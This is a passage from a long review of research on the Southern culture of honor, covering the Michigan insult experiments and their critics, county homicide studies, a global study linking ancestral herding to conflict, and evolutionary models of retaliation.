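In the second and third experiments, some students were insulted in front of others and some were insulted alone. A rational bluffer has no reason to react to an insult that nobody else saw, but Southerners reacted about as strongly either way. That looks like a committed type, or at least a habit that no longer depends on an audience. Cohen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the witnesses were strangers whom the students never expected to see again, so their presence made little difference. Using friends or relatives as witnesses would have been a better test. The result does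 not distinguish committed types from bluffers, but it gives no support to the idea that these students were calculating the effect on their reputations.

### How a textbook retold the experiments

In 2019 the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack compared the original paper with the account in *Social Psychology*, a textbook by Gilovich, Keltner, Chen and Nisbett. The book uses the culture of honor to show students how different research methods fit together. It describes four results, on anger, the story, testosterone and the hallway, all of which matched the predictions. In *Social Psychology Textbook audiT*, published on Replication Index, Schimmack argued that the original results were much more mixed.

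The claim about anger has the weakest support. According to the textbook, insulted Southerners usually showed a flash of anger. In the first experiment, the regional difference in anger was not significant, and in the other two the emotion ratings were weak and inconsistent. Cohen and colleagues blamed this on the gum students chewed for the saliva samples, which kept them from speaking, and called the finding tentative. By 1997, Nisbett was saying without qualification that insulted Southerners "display more anger," according to the University of Michigan's *Psychologist discusses cultures of honor, traditions of violence* (1997).

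Schimmack's other findings are less damaging. He notes that the violent story endings did not recur in the second experiment, that the hormone results were barely significant, and that only the hallway result was statistically clear. According to the textbook, testosterone did not rise in the other groups, but it actually rose by 4 to 6 percent. The textbook also presents the results as one sequence, so a reader could easily think that the same students produced all four, although they came from three separate samples.

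Much can be said in defense of at least the 1996 paper. Schimmack could list the failed measures because Cohen and colleagues had reported them. Their appendix covers 27 measures, of which seven show the predicted effect at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce one or two. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence, because the measures overlap, the choice of test helped results reach significance, and the text mentions other null results that are not in the appendix. Pure luck is still an unlikely explanation.

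The second experiment also did little to replicate the Larry story, because Larry's conduct is a plain affront and the later scenarios were deliberately ambiguous. Schimmack also accuses the researchers of contrasting significant results with null ones without testing whether the two differed. They did test this for some measures, in footnotes. The insult affected Southerners' endings to the fiancée story significantly more than it affected their ambulance stories, and it hurt their expected reputation for manliness significantly more than their expected reputation for other qualities. The criticism holds for the shocks and the boasting questionnaires, for which they offered no such test.

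Schimmack's broader objection, which is hard to answer, is that even if Southern students do react more aggressively to an insult, that does not make them more willing to kill. Cohen and colleagues say much the same, since nobody in their laboratory did anything truly violent. They treat the experiments as one source of evidence alongside the homicide rates and the surveys.

### Attempts to repeat the result

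Schimmack knew of no replication of the three experiments, and no close, well-powered one appears to have followed. If an insult shifts Southerners' responses by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect Northerners', researchers would need about 500 students, 125 in each of the four groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that regional difference with the usual test. The largest original experiment had 173 students, including only 62 Southerners.

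Cohen and colleagues had wanted a replication at a Southern university, because Southerners were a minority at Michigan and might have been touchier for that reason. *Culture of honor, psychopathy, and aggression* (Jones, 2010), a dissertation at Emory University in Atlanta, comes closer to this than most studies. It drew on 144 undergraduates, 81 of whom went through an insult procedure. But Jones was mainly interested in psychopathy, and measured honor culture by region, city size and questionnaire. Honor culture did not change the relationship between psychopathy and aggression. It was related to relational aggression, which means harming people through gossip and rumor, and Jones concluded that there may be limits to its relationship with aggression. These results are discouraging for the theory, but a sample of 81 spread over several measures is too small to refute it.

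Ijzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci (2007) tested the effect of an insult without comparing regions. In *A bumpy train ride*, they had someone bump into Dutch male train travelers and make a degrading remark. Among the insulted men, those who held strongly to honor norms were angrier and less joyful, fearful and resigned than those who did not. They also saw more anger in what they looked at afterwards than men with strong honor norms who had not been insulted. The Michigan students had not shown this effect with photographs of faces. Only 42 men took part, and half of them were not insulted, so each comparison involves a couple of dozen people at most.

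*Adding injury to insult* induced concern for honor experimentally. Insults made people feel threatened if the procedure had led them to think about honor. Unlike a comparison of existing groups, this design can show that thinking about honor changes how people react to an insult. The result also suggests that people from outside honor cultures can briefly react in a similar way.

In another laboratory study by Cohen's own group, someone persistently annoyed the students. Southern students were more polite at first than Northern ones, much like the Southerners who stepped aside at 9 feet. Together, these studies make it fairly likely that people who care about honor take insults harder, but they add much less support for the claim that Southerners do.

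In 2009 P. J. Henry offered a rival explanation, that herders are aggressive because they have low status and are always guarding their self-worth. Jones describes an experiment of Henry's in which low-status participants were more likely to behave aggressively unless they had first had a chance to affirm their worth. But this explanation fits the Michigan experiments badly, because the Southern students there were well off. In the third experiment their families' median income was between $90,000 and $100,000, about $10,000 more than that of the Northerners' families. Low social position probably doesn't explain their reactions to being insulted, although they may have felt looked down on as Southerners.

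### Letters to employers and newspapers

Nisbett and Cohen also ran two experiments outside the laboratory, with participants who had not chosen to enroll at a Northern university. In the first, reported in *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, they sent employers across the United States letters in the name of a job applicant who admitted having killed a man in a conflict over honor. Companies in the South and West were more likely than Northern ones to send understanding and cooperative replies. In the second, they gave newspapers the facts of a stabbing that followed an insult to the attacker's family and had them write the story. Southern and Western papers wrote more sympathetically about the attacker and made the stabbing seem more justified.

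Control versions of both tasks produced no comparable regional gap, so Southern employers and reporters were not simply kinder to criminals. This matches the pattern in the opinion surveys. The evidence for the employers is uneven. Replication Index points out that some of the differences in their replies were not significant, including one with a p-value of .06. Nisbett's 1997 summary, reported by the University of Michigan, again went further than the data. It described Southern employers as "more willing to hire" such people, but the experiment measured the tone and helpfulness of a letter.

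Writing a friendly letter to a killer is also far from killing anyone, but such letters matter because the penalties for violence include lost jobs and a bad reputation as well as prison. If Southern employers and newspapers forgive a man who fought over an insult, he faces a lighter penalty for retaliating than a Northerner would. Cohen and colleagues cite an older and more serious example from H. C. Brearley, who argued in 1934 that in much of the South no jury would convict a man of murder if the victim had insulted him and he had warned that he would kill unless the victim took it back. Cohen adds that Southern and Western states tend to have looser gun laws and more lenient rules on self-defense. Such leniency from institutions might be one reason the norms have lasted.

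### What students can reveal about a norm's origin

The experimenters randomly chose which students to insult, but they could not randomly assign where students grew up. They could therefore conclude that the insult caused a reaction and that it affected Southern students more than Northern ones, but they could not tell which part of a Southern upbringing was responsible for the difference.

Cohen and colleagues did rule out some other explanations. In the third experiment, the Southern and Northern students were alike in churchgoing, parents' education, test scores and much else. The Southerners were an inch taller and more of them played varsity sports, but leaving out the athletes changed the main results very little. Self-selection is harder to rule out. In Reason, Wright remarks that for Southerners "going North" to college usually means Vanderbilt or Duke, so those who end up in Michigan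 are unusual. Like Cohen and colleagues, he expects that more typical Southerners would react more strongly. That is plausible, but nobody has checked, and the Michigan students may instead react more strongly because being far from home makes them more aware of being Southern.

None of this evidence bears on whether the norm began with herding. The students had grown up in prosperous families in the late twentieth century and had not learned about insults by guarding livestock. The norm could make a student stand his ground in a hallway whether it began with cattle theft, slavery or dueling among gentlemen. Nisbett and Cohen knew this and called the herding origin "the weakest part of our thesis."

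Wright objects that if the theory were right, Northerners of Scotch-Irish descent should be as violent as Southerners, and he doubts that they are. Nisbett and Cohen could answer that those families moved to places with working courts, where the old norm was no longer useful. But this answer attributes Southern violence mostly to weak law, and leaves it unclear what herding adds.

Researchers could in principle learn a little by comparing students from hill counties, where early settlers kept animals, with students from the old plantation lowlands to see who reacts more to the bump. But sixty Southerners from more than a dozen states are far too few for that. Nisbett and Cohen instead compared homicide rates in Southern counties suited to herding with rates in those suited to farming, and other researchers soon disputed their findings.

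## Testing the link between herding and violence since 2000

Nisbett and Andrew Reaves looked for an effect of herding by comparing counties within the rural South, so differences between South and North could not explain what they found. They reported that white men's homicide rates were higher in counties with hills and dry plains, which suit grazing, than in counties with moist plains, which suit cotton and other crops. But the hills were also remote and often poor, so the counties suited to herding may have had fewer courts and sheriffs.

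Colin Loftin, who had helped build the structural poverty index in 1974, soon reexamined the comparison with two colleagues. Their paper, *Herding and Homicide* (Chu, Loftin and Rivera 2000), questioned whether the link between herding and homicide was real. The three then reanalyzed Cohen's finding that stable Southern communities have more killings over arguments, in *Do Strong Communities Increase Homicide?* (Rivera, Chu and Loftin 2002). The economist Pauline Grosjean cites both articles as evidence that earlier researchers had struggled to tie homicide firmly to any one of ecology, ethnic origin or social organization.

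Other county studies also gave the theory little support. *Violent South* (Andreescu, Shutt and Vito, 2011) tested Cohen's prediction in Appalachia, using killings over arguments from 1990 to 1992. Stable communities had more of these killings in both the northern and southern parts of the region, but only the northern result was statistically significant, the reverse of what Cohen expected. Counties where most churchgoers belonged to conservative Protestant denominations also had more of these killings, so religion may have mattered where community stability didn't.

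Poverty also remained a serious rival explanation. *Regional variation in the effect of structural factors on homicide* (2007) found that white homicide in rural counties around 2000 was higher in the former Confederacy, but that a measure of resource deprivation accounted for the difference. Deprivation had a weaker effect in the South than elsewhere, as one would expect if the norm there gives even comfortable men a reason to fight. Poverty alone does not explain this weaker effect well.

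### Presbyterians, cattle and pigs

*Heritage of Herding and Southern Homicide* (Baller, Zevenbergen and Messner, 2009) used county records of livestock and churches from 1850, whereas soil data show only whether people could have herded in a county. It measured livestock as cattle and pigs per person, and used the Presbyterian share of a county's churches as a proxy for Scots-Irish settlers, most of whom were Presbyterian. The sample covered 497 counties and county clusters in 12 Southern states.

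Among places where livestock had been plentiful, those with a larger share of Presbyterian churches in 1850 had more argument-related killings by white men in recent times, even after controls for many historical and present-day conditions. Places that had depended more on crops had fewer such killings. The combination of churches and livestock fits Nisbett and Cohen's account better than either factor alone, because their account depends on both people who brought the code and an economy in which it was useful.

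Baller and colleagues controlled for slavery mainly to check that it wasn't producing the herding result, and found that places more dependent on slavery in 1850 also had more killing by white men. This is awkward for the theory, because Nisbett and Cohen had cited high homicide in areas without slavery as evidence against slavery as a cause. With livestock and churches in the same analysis, herding and slavery both seem to matter.

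The historian Randolph Roth objected to the whole approach in *American Homicide* (2009). He counted homicides back to the colonial period using court records, coroners' inquests and newspapers, and found that rates in the same places rose and fell severalfold within a few decades. Killings surged in the Southern backcountry during the Revolution and across much of the South during the Civil War and Reconstruction. White homicide was low before the Civil War in some mountain counties where herding settlers should have had the most influence. Roth argued that homicide depends mainly on whether people regard their government as stable and legitimate and feel some fellowship with one another.

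A constant culture cannot explain rates that change so much. A culture whose effects depend on enforcement might, because the hypothesis says that retaliation is most useful when the courts stop working, as they did during those wars. But weak enforcement would then explain the timing. To show that herding also matters, a study would have to find that violence rose more in counties with more herders after the same collapse of the courts. Roth's figures also reveal a weakness in any study that relates settlers of 1790 or churches of 1850 to homicide around 2000. Such a study skips the years in between, when the supposed effect may have disappeared and come back.

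### Where the Scots-Irish settled

*A History of Violence* (Grosjean 2011) is the most detailed American test. It takes Scottish and Irish origins from the 1790 census, the only one before 1840 with information on where settlers were from. Protestants, mainly from Ulster, made up three-quarters of the people who left Ireland between 1700 and 1776, so "Irish" in 1790 mostly means Scots-Irish. But the enumerators recorded names rather than birthplaces, and the Census Bureau later inferred origins from surnames, so a Scots-Irish family called Brown could easily have been counted as English. As a check, Grosjean used American-born Presbyterians around 1900 in place of the surname-based origins.

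In the Deep South, every additional hundred Scottish or Scots-Irish settlers in a county in 1790 was associated with a 10 percent higher homicide rate between 2000 and 2007. The increase was 16 percent for white offenders, and there was no significant association for other offenders. The average Deep Southern county had 412 of these settlers in a population of about 12,000. If the percentages compound, an average county would have about one and a half times the homicide rate of an otherwise similar county with no such settlers, and nearly twice the rate for white offenders.

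The Scots-Irish made up only 3 or 4 percent of the early population, a small share to account for so large an effect. Grosjean's explanation is that their neighbors copied them. The presence of settlers from other countries was associated with more violence in counties where the Scots-Irish share was larger, as one would expect if a man is at a disadvantage when his neighbors retaliate and he doesn't. The same pattern could arise if identifying the Scots-Irish by surname missed many families.

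The kinds of violence affected fit the theory fairly well. The effect appeared in homicides between acquaintances and in aggravated assaults, but not in killings of strangers or lovers. Killings connected with rape were less common in Southern counties with more Scots-Irish settlers. Grosjean suggests that attackers may have feared a woman's male relatives, which would be a rare sign of deterrence in the American data.

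As Wright had suspected, Scots-Irish settlement did not predict homicide outside the South. Grosjean takes this as evidence that the norm lasted only where formal institutions were weak. The effect was stronger in parts of the South that had been sparsely populated, where law enforcement was harder to provide. It disappeared where newspaper circulation was high in 1840. Newspaper circulation is used as a proxy for good institutions because no county-level measure of courts exists for that period, but it also reflects the presence of towns, literacy and wealth. An analysis using recent state-level ratings of court quality gave a similar result without dividing the country into regions.

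A county's pastoral past predicted homicide only in the South, and only where Scots or Scots-Irish had settled. Herding alone was apparently not enough to create the norm in America, even on a poorly policed frontier. This supports the idea that settlers brought a code with them and that some places preserved it. It gives less support to the idea that herding produces such a code wherever law is weak, the claim that would apply to other societies.

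Scots-Irish settlement still predicted later homicide after Grosjean controlled for terrain, past land use, farm output, slavery, poverty, inequality and police numbers. This makes it less likely that the Scots-Irish simply chose, or could only afford, places that would have become violent anyway. English, German, Dutch and French settlement showed no such relationship. Grosjean also used distance from Shallow Ford, a crossroads on the route to the backcountry, to isolate settlement that depended on the road rather than on a county's attractions, but this distance probably also tracks distance from the coast and its older courts. Larsen, Lenz and Mikkelborg (2025) found a similar persistence among people who move within the United States. In *Migration and the Persistence of Violence*, they report that the historical homicide rate of a migrant's birth state still predicts the migrant's homicide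 risk elsewhere.

### Herding and armed conflict across the world

If herding itself produces norms of revenge, the effect should also appear in herding societies far from Scotland and Carolina. *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* (Cao, Enke and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to find it. The study starts from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database in which the anthropologist George Peter Murdock described 1,265 societies as they were before industrialization, or as close to that as the sources allowed.

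Their herding index is the share of a society's living that came from animals, counted only if its main animal was one that people take to pasture, such as sheep, cattle, camels or reindeer. A society that got 40 percent of its living from cattle scores 0.4, but one that got the same share from pigs scores 0, because pigs usually stay near the house and are harder to steal. Across 1,127 societies the average is 0.14. About a third score below 0.05, and only one in twenty scores above 0.5.

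To connect these scores to the present, Cao and colleagues matched each of more than 7,000 living languages to a society in the *Atlas*, so a Portuguese speaker in Brazil gets the score of the Portuguese. This handles migration sensibly on a world scale, but it gives all native English speakers in the United States the same herding score. Because the index cannot distinguish a Scots-Irish county in Tennessee from a Puritan one in Massachusetts, the global study does not test the Southern case.

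The conflict data came from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and covered incidents from 1989 to 2016 in which an organized group used armed force and killed at least one person. Cao and colleagues left out wars between governments, because generals choose where to fight those. They compared language groups within the same country, so national wealth and institutions cannot account for the differences. They also controlled for early settlement patterns, early political hierarchy, population density, ethnic divisions, night lights as a measure of development, ruggedness of the terrain, and the share of land used for grazing today.

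With these controls, the coefficient on herding was 0.91, on a scale that compresses large counts of conflict events. Language groups whose ancestors were 16 percentage points (one standard deviation) more dependent on herding had about a tenth of a standard deviation more conflict, which Cao and colleagues translate into 0.13 additional events over the period. For a group that already has many events, the same difference in herding corresponds to roughly 15 percent more events. The effect was about the same size whether or not the clashes involved government forces.

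Many clashes with a government are small. The median one killed two people, and 82 percent lasted a single day. Cao and colleagues give the example of someone who kills a policeman for wronging their family, which would count as civil conflict. Such a killing is recognizably honor violence, though it is very different from cattle theft.

### Do herders start conflicts or continue them?

If people know that herders retaliate, they should leave herders alone, so it isn't obvious that the theory predicts more conflict among herders. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that in a subgame perfect equilibrium the first attack should never happen. They suppose that it sometimes happens anyway, because somebody misreads a threat or the person who orders the attack doesn't suffer all the consequences. First attacks would then be no more common among herders than among other people, but more violence would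 follow them.

When a group had no conflict in one year, its herding past did not predict conflict in the next. After a year with many conflict events, a historical reliance on herding that was 16 percentage points higher was associated with roughly 30 percent more events. In monthly data, the effect was largest in the first month after an earlier incident and almost gone after four months. In data divided into ten-day periods, it was gone after about 40 days. The researchers cite ethnographic accounts in which warriors strike back promptly so that the enemy understands what the attack is for, which may explain why the effect fades so quickly even though feuds can last for generations.

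Herders may well have slightly more first attacks too, even though the yearly estimates show no effect in peaceful years. Over the whole 28 years, groups that had relied entirely on herding were an estimated 13 percentage points more likely than groups without herding to have any conflict. That is about half a point a year, too small for the yearly estimates to detect. With the stricter of the two methods for calculating the margin of error, the 13-point difference could be due to chance. For conflicts that did not involve a government, however, the difference was 18 points and statistically significant.

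Even a true effect of zero would be hard to interpret, because two opposing effects could cancel out. Animals on open pasture tempt thieves, while a reputation for revenge discourages them. To measure deterrence directly, researchers would have to compare herders with and without such a reputation.

Timing alone also cannot identify revenge, because incidents cluster in any continuing military campaign, even one in which the same side attacks twice. Cao and colleagues therefore turned to a second source, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, which includes short descriptions of incidents in Africa. They searched about 130,000 descriptions for words related to punishment, retaliation and revenge, and found 1,973 matches. In one, soldiers killed a youth for looting, and his group killed six policemen and four soldiers in return.

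Cao and colleagues then sorted 2,286 African language groups into those with no conflict, those with conflict but no incidents described as revenge, and those with at least one revenge incident. Herding strongly predicted the last category, with a coefficient of 2.6, and barely predicted the middle one, at 0.2. With controls, the coefficients were 3.1 and 0.8, and the difference remained significant. They got a similar result when they had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the descriptions instead of using a word list.

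This evidence for the revenge explanation is weaker than it looks, because groups with more conflict are more likely to end up in the revenge category even if their motives are the same as everyone else's. Only about 1.5 percent of incidents matched the word list. At that rate, a group with 5 incidents has a 7 percent chance of at least one match, and a group with 100 incidents has a 78 percent chance. Herding groups have more conflict, so the share of each group's incidents that involve revenge would be a better measure.

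Another analysis in the study avoids this flaw by treating each incident separately. Incident descriptions that mention herders were more likely to also mention revenge, even among descriptions of similar length from the same country, year and source. This result concerns people who herd now, not the descendants of herders, and reporters may be more likely to use the word "revenge" when herders are involved. It is still the study's most direct link between herding and a stated motive.

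### Stories, moral codes and survey answers

Armed conflict has many causes, so Cao and colleagues also looked for evidence of the norms themselves. To measure past norms, they used the folklorist Yuri Berezkin's catalog of 2,564 story motifs and the peoples who told them. They took a list of concepts related to violence, deterrence, punishment and revenge, and calculated what share of it appeared in the tales of each of 1,135 societies. They adjusted for how thoroughly folklorists had studied each society, since a larger collection of tales will contain more concepts of every kind.

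Herding societies had more of these concepts in their stories. The difference was about as large for punishment and revenge alone, so it does not depend on the words used to build the list that would also appear in any shepherd's story about a wolf, such as "predator," "guard" and "defend." But stories about revenge can also warn against it, and a count of themes does not distinguish those stories from ones that approve of it.

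Anthropologists' ratings of moral attitudes are more direct evidence. Coders had rated whether people disapproved of violence, tolerated it, accepted it or valued it in 60 societies from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, whose creators chose societies that were largely independent of one another. Herding was associated with greater acceptance of violence against other societies and against members of one's own society outside the local community. The relationship was weak for violence within the local community and could easily be due to chance. The American studies found honor violence mostly among acquaintances, so the two lines of research may concern somewhat different norms.

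To measure present-day attitudes, they used the Global Preferences Survey, which asked representative samples in 76 countries how willing people were to punish someone who treated them unfairly, to punish someone who treated others unfairly, and to take revenge for a serious injustice even if doing so left them worse off. The survey didn't record ethnicity, so they assigned each of the roughly 74,000 respondents the average herding score of people in that respondent's region.

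The table below converts the main estimates, with controls, into the change associated with one standard deviation more herding. Depending on the sample, that is between 15 and 23 percentage points. Where Cao and colleagues give two margins of error, the t value comes from the larger one. A t value of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Outcome | Sample | Change with one standard deviation more herding | t value |
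|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conflict events, 1989–2016 | 6,239 language groups | 0.10 standard deviations | 2.7 |
| Any conflict event in the period | 6,239 language groups | 2 percentage points, from an average of 22% | 1.5 |
| Honor-related concepts in folklore | 1,107 societies | 4 percentage points, from an average of 50% | 3.6 |
| Acceptance of violence against other societies (0–3) | 60 societies | 0.2 points | 1.8 |
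| Acceptance of violence in own society (0–3) | 60 societies | 0.3 points | 1.8 |
| Acceptance of violence in own community (0–3) | 60 societies | 0.1 points | 1.0 |
| Would punish unfairness to oneself (0–10) | 74,030 people | 0.2 points | 2.0 |
| Would punish unfairness to others (0–10) | 74,018 people | 0.2 points | 2.0 |
| Would take revenge despite the cost (0–10) | 74,781 people | 0.15 points | 1.4 |

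All of the estimates are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small. On the survey's combined index of the three questions, the difference between men and women is about twice the difference associated with one standard deviation more herding. The question about taking revenge comes closest to measuring a retaliatory disposition, and it has the weakest result of the three. Willingness to punish people who are unfair to others is at least as strongly related to herding as willingness to take revenge is, although a man can have that attitude without caring about his own standing.

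The three questions measure people's own inclinations, not what they think of a man who lets an injury pass. Vignoles and colleagues found that beliefs about what one's society expects explained more than personal inclinations did. The survey could therefore understate the norm, or its results could reflect a general preference for fairness.

Respondents in regions with a herding past were also somewhat more likely to believe that others have good intentions. Cao and colleagues suggest, while warning that the explanation is after the fact, that people take care not to wrong one another where a wrong can set off a cycle of violence. The courteous Southerners in the Michigan hallway seem to fit this explanation. It is attractive, but if the survey had found distrust, the threat of theft could have explained that just as easily.

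### Relatives, terrain and reverse causation

If an ancestral people had both cattle and feuds, its fifty descendant groups may have inherited both, and the correlation among them would then be evidence from only one case. The 7,000 languages in the conflict analysis match only about 1,100 societies in the *Atlas*, many of which are related. Cao and colleagues adjusted their margins of error for languages that share an *Atlas* society and, separately, for groups in the same country. For folklore they also adjusted for whole language families, and the result held. The sample of 60 societies was designed to avoid this problem, but it is so small that its estimates are imprecise. Using the family tree of languages to test whether revenge norms tended to follow a change to herding would address the problem more thoroughly.

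The evidence is convincing that mountains don't explain the link between herding and conflict. People often suspect them because they shelter both flocks and rebels, but controlling for ruggedness hardly changed the herding estimate, and rugged areas within countries had less conflict. Controlling for temperature, rainfall, rivers and distance from the capital or a border didn't change the estimate much either.

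Violent peoples may have taken up herding, rather than herders becoming violent. In an earlier draft, *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (2022), Cao and colleagues argued against this, saying that ecology mostly determines how people make a living, since some land is good for grazing and little else. They attributed the "vast majority" of the variation in herding to ecology. But the correlation between herding and the suitability of the land is 0.59, so suitability accounts for about 35 percent of the variation. A better measure would probably raise that figure, but history and choice could still explain a good deal of the variation. A warlike group could also have seized the best pastures from its neighbors.

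They also did not use suitability for herding in place of actual herding, which would have been the natural way to rule this out. In the 2025 version they explain that the available measure doesn't cover the Americas, and that it was built by predicting herding from geography, so it may carry over the same biases. Both reasons are fair, but the study still shows only a correlation, as they acknowledge, and dry land itself could cause conflict over water and grazing.

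The conflicts could also come from present-day herding rather than inherited norms. In parts of Africa, herders move with the seasons, and when the rains fail they bring their animals onto farmland before the harvest is in. Eoin McGuirk and Nunn have shown that this leads to fighting. Cao and colleagues point out that such fighting happens on farmers' land, while the conflicts they study happen on the territory of traditional herders. They also found the link between herding and conflict among groups that did not migrate, and in both the growing season and the rest of the year. The link remained when they controlled for migratory herding among a group's neighbors. For non-migratory groups, though, the estimate for clashes with governments was no longer significant in the worldwide data.

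These checks make it unlikely that crop damage explains the whole result, but they do not show that the norm persists after people stop herding. Cao and colleagues did not know how much each group still depends on herding, and the amount of grazing land is only a rough measure of this. Many Somali or Fulani families still own herds that someone could steal, so a reputation for revenge may be as useful to them as it was to their ancestors.

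Weak enforcement is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. Comparing groups within a country removes differences between governments, but police and courts usually reach dry pastures less reliably than towns. Cao and colleagues concede that they can't rule out local differences in institutions. They argue that any hidden factor would have to be correlated with herding, have no effect until a first attack, and produce only vengeful conflicts. By their statistical test for omitted variables, hidden factors would also have to matter four or five times as much as all their controls together to explain the result.

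A lack of police meets most of these requirements. It is common where people herd, and it means that victims of a first attack can turn only to their relatives. It should also make first attacks more frequent, and the finding for peaceful years is too imprecise to contradict that. The omitted-variable test only partly addresses this concern, because it uses the measured factors to judge how much the unmeasured ones could matter, and none of the controls directly measures whether a victim could get help from a court.

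### Herding, or anything easy to steal?

Researchers singled out herders because their wealth is mobile and therefore easy to steal. If that is the cause, other portable wealth should have the same effect, and animals that are hard to steal should not. Cao and colleagues did not test this, because they left measures of other economic activities out of their comparisons on the grounds that more of one activity automatically means less of another.

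Pigs would make a good test. The global index gives pig keepers a score of 0, yet the highlands of New Guinea, where pigs are the main form of wealth, are well known for payback killings. In the American South, farmers let their pigs forage in the woods, where anyone could take them, and Baller and colleagues counted pigs together with cattle. How easy an animal is to steal depends on how people keep it as well as on its species, so an index of exposure to theft would have to record both. It might also include stored grain, coin and other goods that a raider can carry.

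Planters mainly produced cotton and tobacco rather than livestock, yet they had honor norms strong enough to support dueling. Nisbett's early account attributed these norms to cavalier ancestry, and the later theory barely addresses them. Grosjean controlled for slavery, which helps keep it from biasing the estimate for Scots-Irish settlers but does not explain the planters' norms. Slavery itself may have rewarded a reputation for violence, because masters relied on private force and the law seldom interfered. Or gentlemen may have dueled to show rank, as the family in Thrasher and Handfield's other model signals its quality.

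Comparisons between countries give mixed results. In their 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues found more conflict and more willingness to take revenge in countries whose people have more herding in their ancestry. The evidence on homicide is weaker. In *Herding and Homicide Across Nations*, Altheimer (2013) tested whether countries with more herding have more homicide, whether the type of herding matters, and whether the effect is greater in weak states. The study found little support for the first proposition and no consistent support for the third. The third result is more damaging to the theory, under which a reputation for revenge should be most valuable in weak states.

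Policing and organized crime vary so much between countries that they may hide a modest effect of herding on homicide within them. In the 2010s Honduras and El Salvador had some of the highest homicide rates in the world, mainly because of gangs, while Saudi Arabia, whose language groups average 0.64 on the herding index, reported a low rate. A norm that directs revenge at outsiders might also increase armed conflict without increasing homicide, which would reconcile Altheimer's result with that of Cao and colleagues. Still, Nisbett and Cohen's theory was about homicide, and its prediction failed in a worldwide test.

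Studying gangs may reveal more about the cause of the violence than studying herders does. A drug dealer's stock is valuable and easy to carry off, and he can't report its theft to the police. He faces the same problem as a herder, but without the animals or the borderland ancestors. Researchers could start to separate the effect of herding from that of exposure to theft by studying drug dealers, and herders whose animals the courts protect.

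## Models of how a readiness to retaliate spreads, 2003 to 2026

Field data have not separated the effect of herding from that of weak enforcement, partly because researchers cannot remove the police from one valley of herders and leave the next valley unchanged. In a formal model, they can change one condition at a time. They usually start with a mixed population, let successful strategies spread, and see whether retaliators become more common. In most of these models, retaliation spreads under much the same conditions, but the kind of avenger that emerges varies, mainly because the modelers allowed different strategies.

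### Adding reputation to the hawk-dove game

McElreath's *Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (2003) begins with the hawk-dove game, which biologists use to study fights over food or territory. Two players want something worth V. Hawks fight for it and doves do not. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C through injury, so each can expect (V − C)/2. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets 0. Two doves get V/2 each.

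If C is larger than V, hawks do well only while they are fairly rare. Without reputations, the share of hawks settles at V/C. If V is 4 and C is 10, 40 percent of players are hawks and 16 percent of meetings turn into fights.

McElreath added players who give way to known fighters and stand up to people who have backed down before. A fight then affects later contests as well as the present one. This strategy does well when the prize is large compared with the harm of losing a fight, when communities are stable, and when people generally know one another's reputations.

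A calculation much simpler than McElreath's shows why these conditions matter. Suppose a man must decide whether to fight another hawk. Backing down gives him 0, and fighting gives him (V − C)/2, which is negative. Afterwards, opponents who know his record will yield to him if he fought and take the prize if he backed down, so a good record is worth V in each of those meetings. If he expects m more meetings, and a share k of his opponents will know his record, he should fight when

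k × m × V > (C − V)/2.

When V is 4, C is 10 and half of his opponents know his record, two more meetings are enough. If only one in ten knows it, he needs eight. People in a stable community can expect more meetings, and their neighbors are more likely to remember what they did.

McElreath also found that people can become more willing to fight and yet fight less, because they yield to opponents with fierce reputations. *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* reports experimental results consistent with an earlier experiment by Przepiorka and colleagues, in which credible reputations for fighting ability eventually reduced conflict and players sorted themselves into a hierarchy. *Honor in the Wild* applies similar reasoning to schools. A student who cares about honor may be more violent than his classmates, but that effect could shrink in a classroom full of students known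 to retaliate. If fierce reputations do prevent fights, a strong honor norm could exist alongside few killings, so the homicide rates that Cohen and others used are a doubtful measure of it.

*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* examines what happens when challengers must spend effort to learn whether a defender will retaliate. If nearly all defenders retaliate, checking is wasted effort, so challengers stop doing it. Defenders who would not retaliate then lose nothing by it, and they become more common until attacking at random is worthwhile. Deterrence that looks secure when reputations are known without effort can therefore fail when learning them takes even a little.

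The hawk-dove game also fails to distinguish an owner from a thief, so a raider with a fierce reputation does as well as a herder with one. Biologists often add the "bourgeois" rule, under which owners fight for what they hold and intruders yield. This rule is stable, but in the basic game so is the opposite rule, under which owners yield to intruders. To explain why the opposite rule almost never occurs in nature, theorists have to assume another difference between owners and intruders, such as that owners value the property more.

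### Four strategies on a grid

Nowak and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, separated those who start fights from those who answer them. They simulated a population on a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns. Each simulated person, or agent, had links to the 48 nearest others and, on average, to one more at a random distance. A quarter of the agents started with each of four strategies:

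- Aggressive agents attack anyone who seems weaker than they are.
- Honor agents always fight back, even against someone stronger.
- Rational agents fight back only if they think they are stronger, and otherwise surrender.
- Interest agents call the police.

The interest strategy corresponds to a dignity culture. Aggressive agents started most of the confrontations, although honor agents occasionally started one too.

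Every agent has a strength and a reputation. Fights reduce an agent's strength, which slowly recovers, but the agent dies if it falls too low. Other agents cannot see this strength. They see only the agent's reputation, which is their estimate of how likely it is to stand up to a challenge and win. Reputation starts out equal to strength but can rise above it.

| Response to the challenge | Challenger's reputation | Target's reputation | Strength |
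|---|---|---|---|
| Target fights and wins | Falls | Rises a lot | Both lose some, the challenger more |
| Target fights and loses | Rises a little | Rises moderately | Both lose some, the target more |
| Target gives up | Rises more than after a won fight | Falls by the same amount | Target loses less than in a lost fight |
| Target calls the police, who come | Falls as after a lost fight | Falls more than after giving up | Challenger loses more than in a lost fight |
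| Target calls the police, who don't come | Rises more than if the target gives up | Falls a lot | Target loses a lot |

When an agent died of weakness or old age, a new one took its place and usually copied the strategy of one of the dead agent's contacts. Occasionally the newcomer got a random strategy instead, so a strategy that had died out could return.

Nowak and colleagues varied the chance that the police would act effectively when called, from 0 to 100 percent. They also varied the toughness of the environment, meaning the share of maximum strength that an agent needed to survive, from 5 to 60 percent. They ran 10 simulations of 50,000 steps for each of 5,500 combinations and averaged the results after step 20,000, once the starting conditions no longer mattered.

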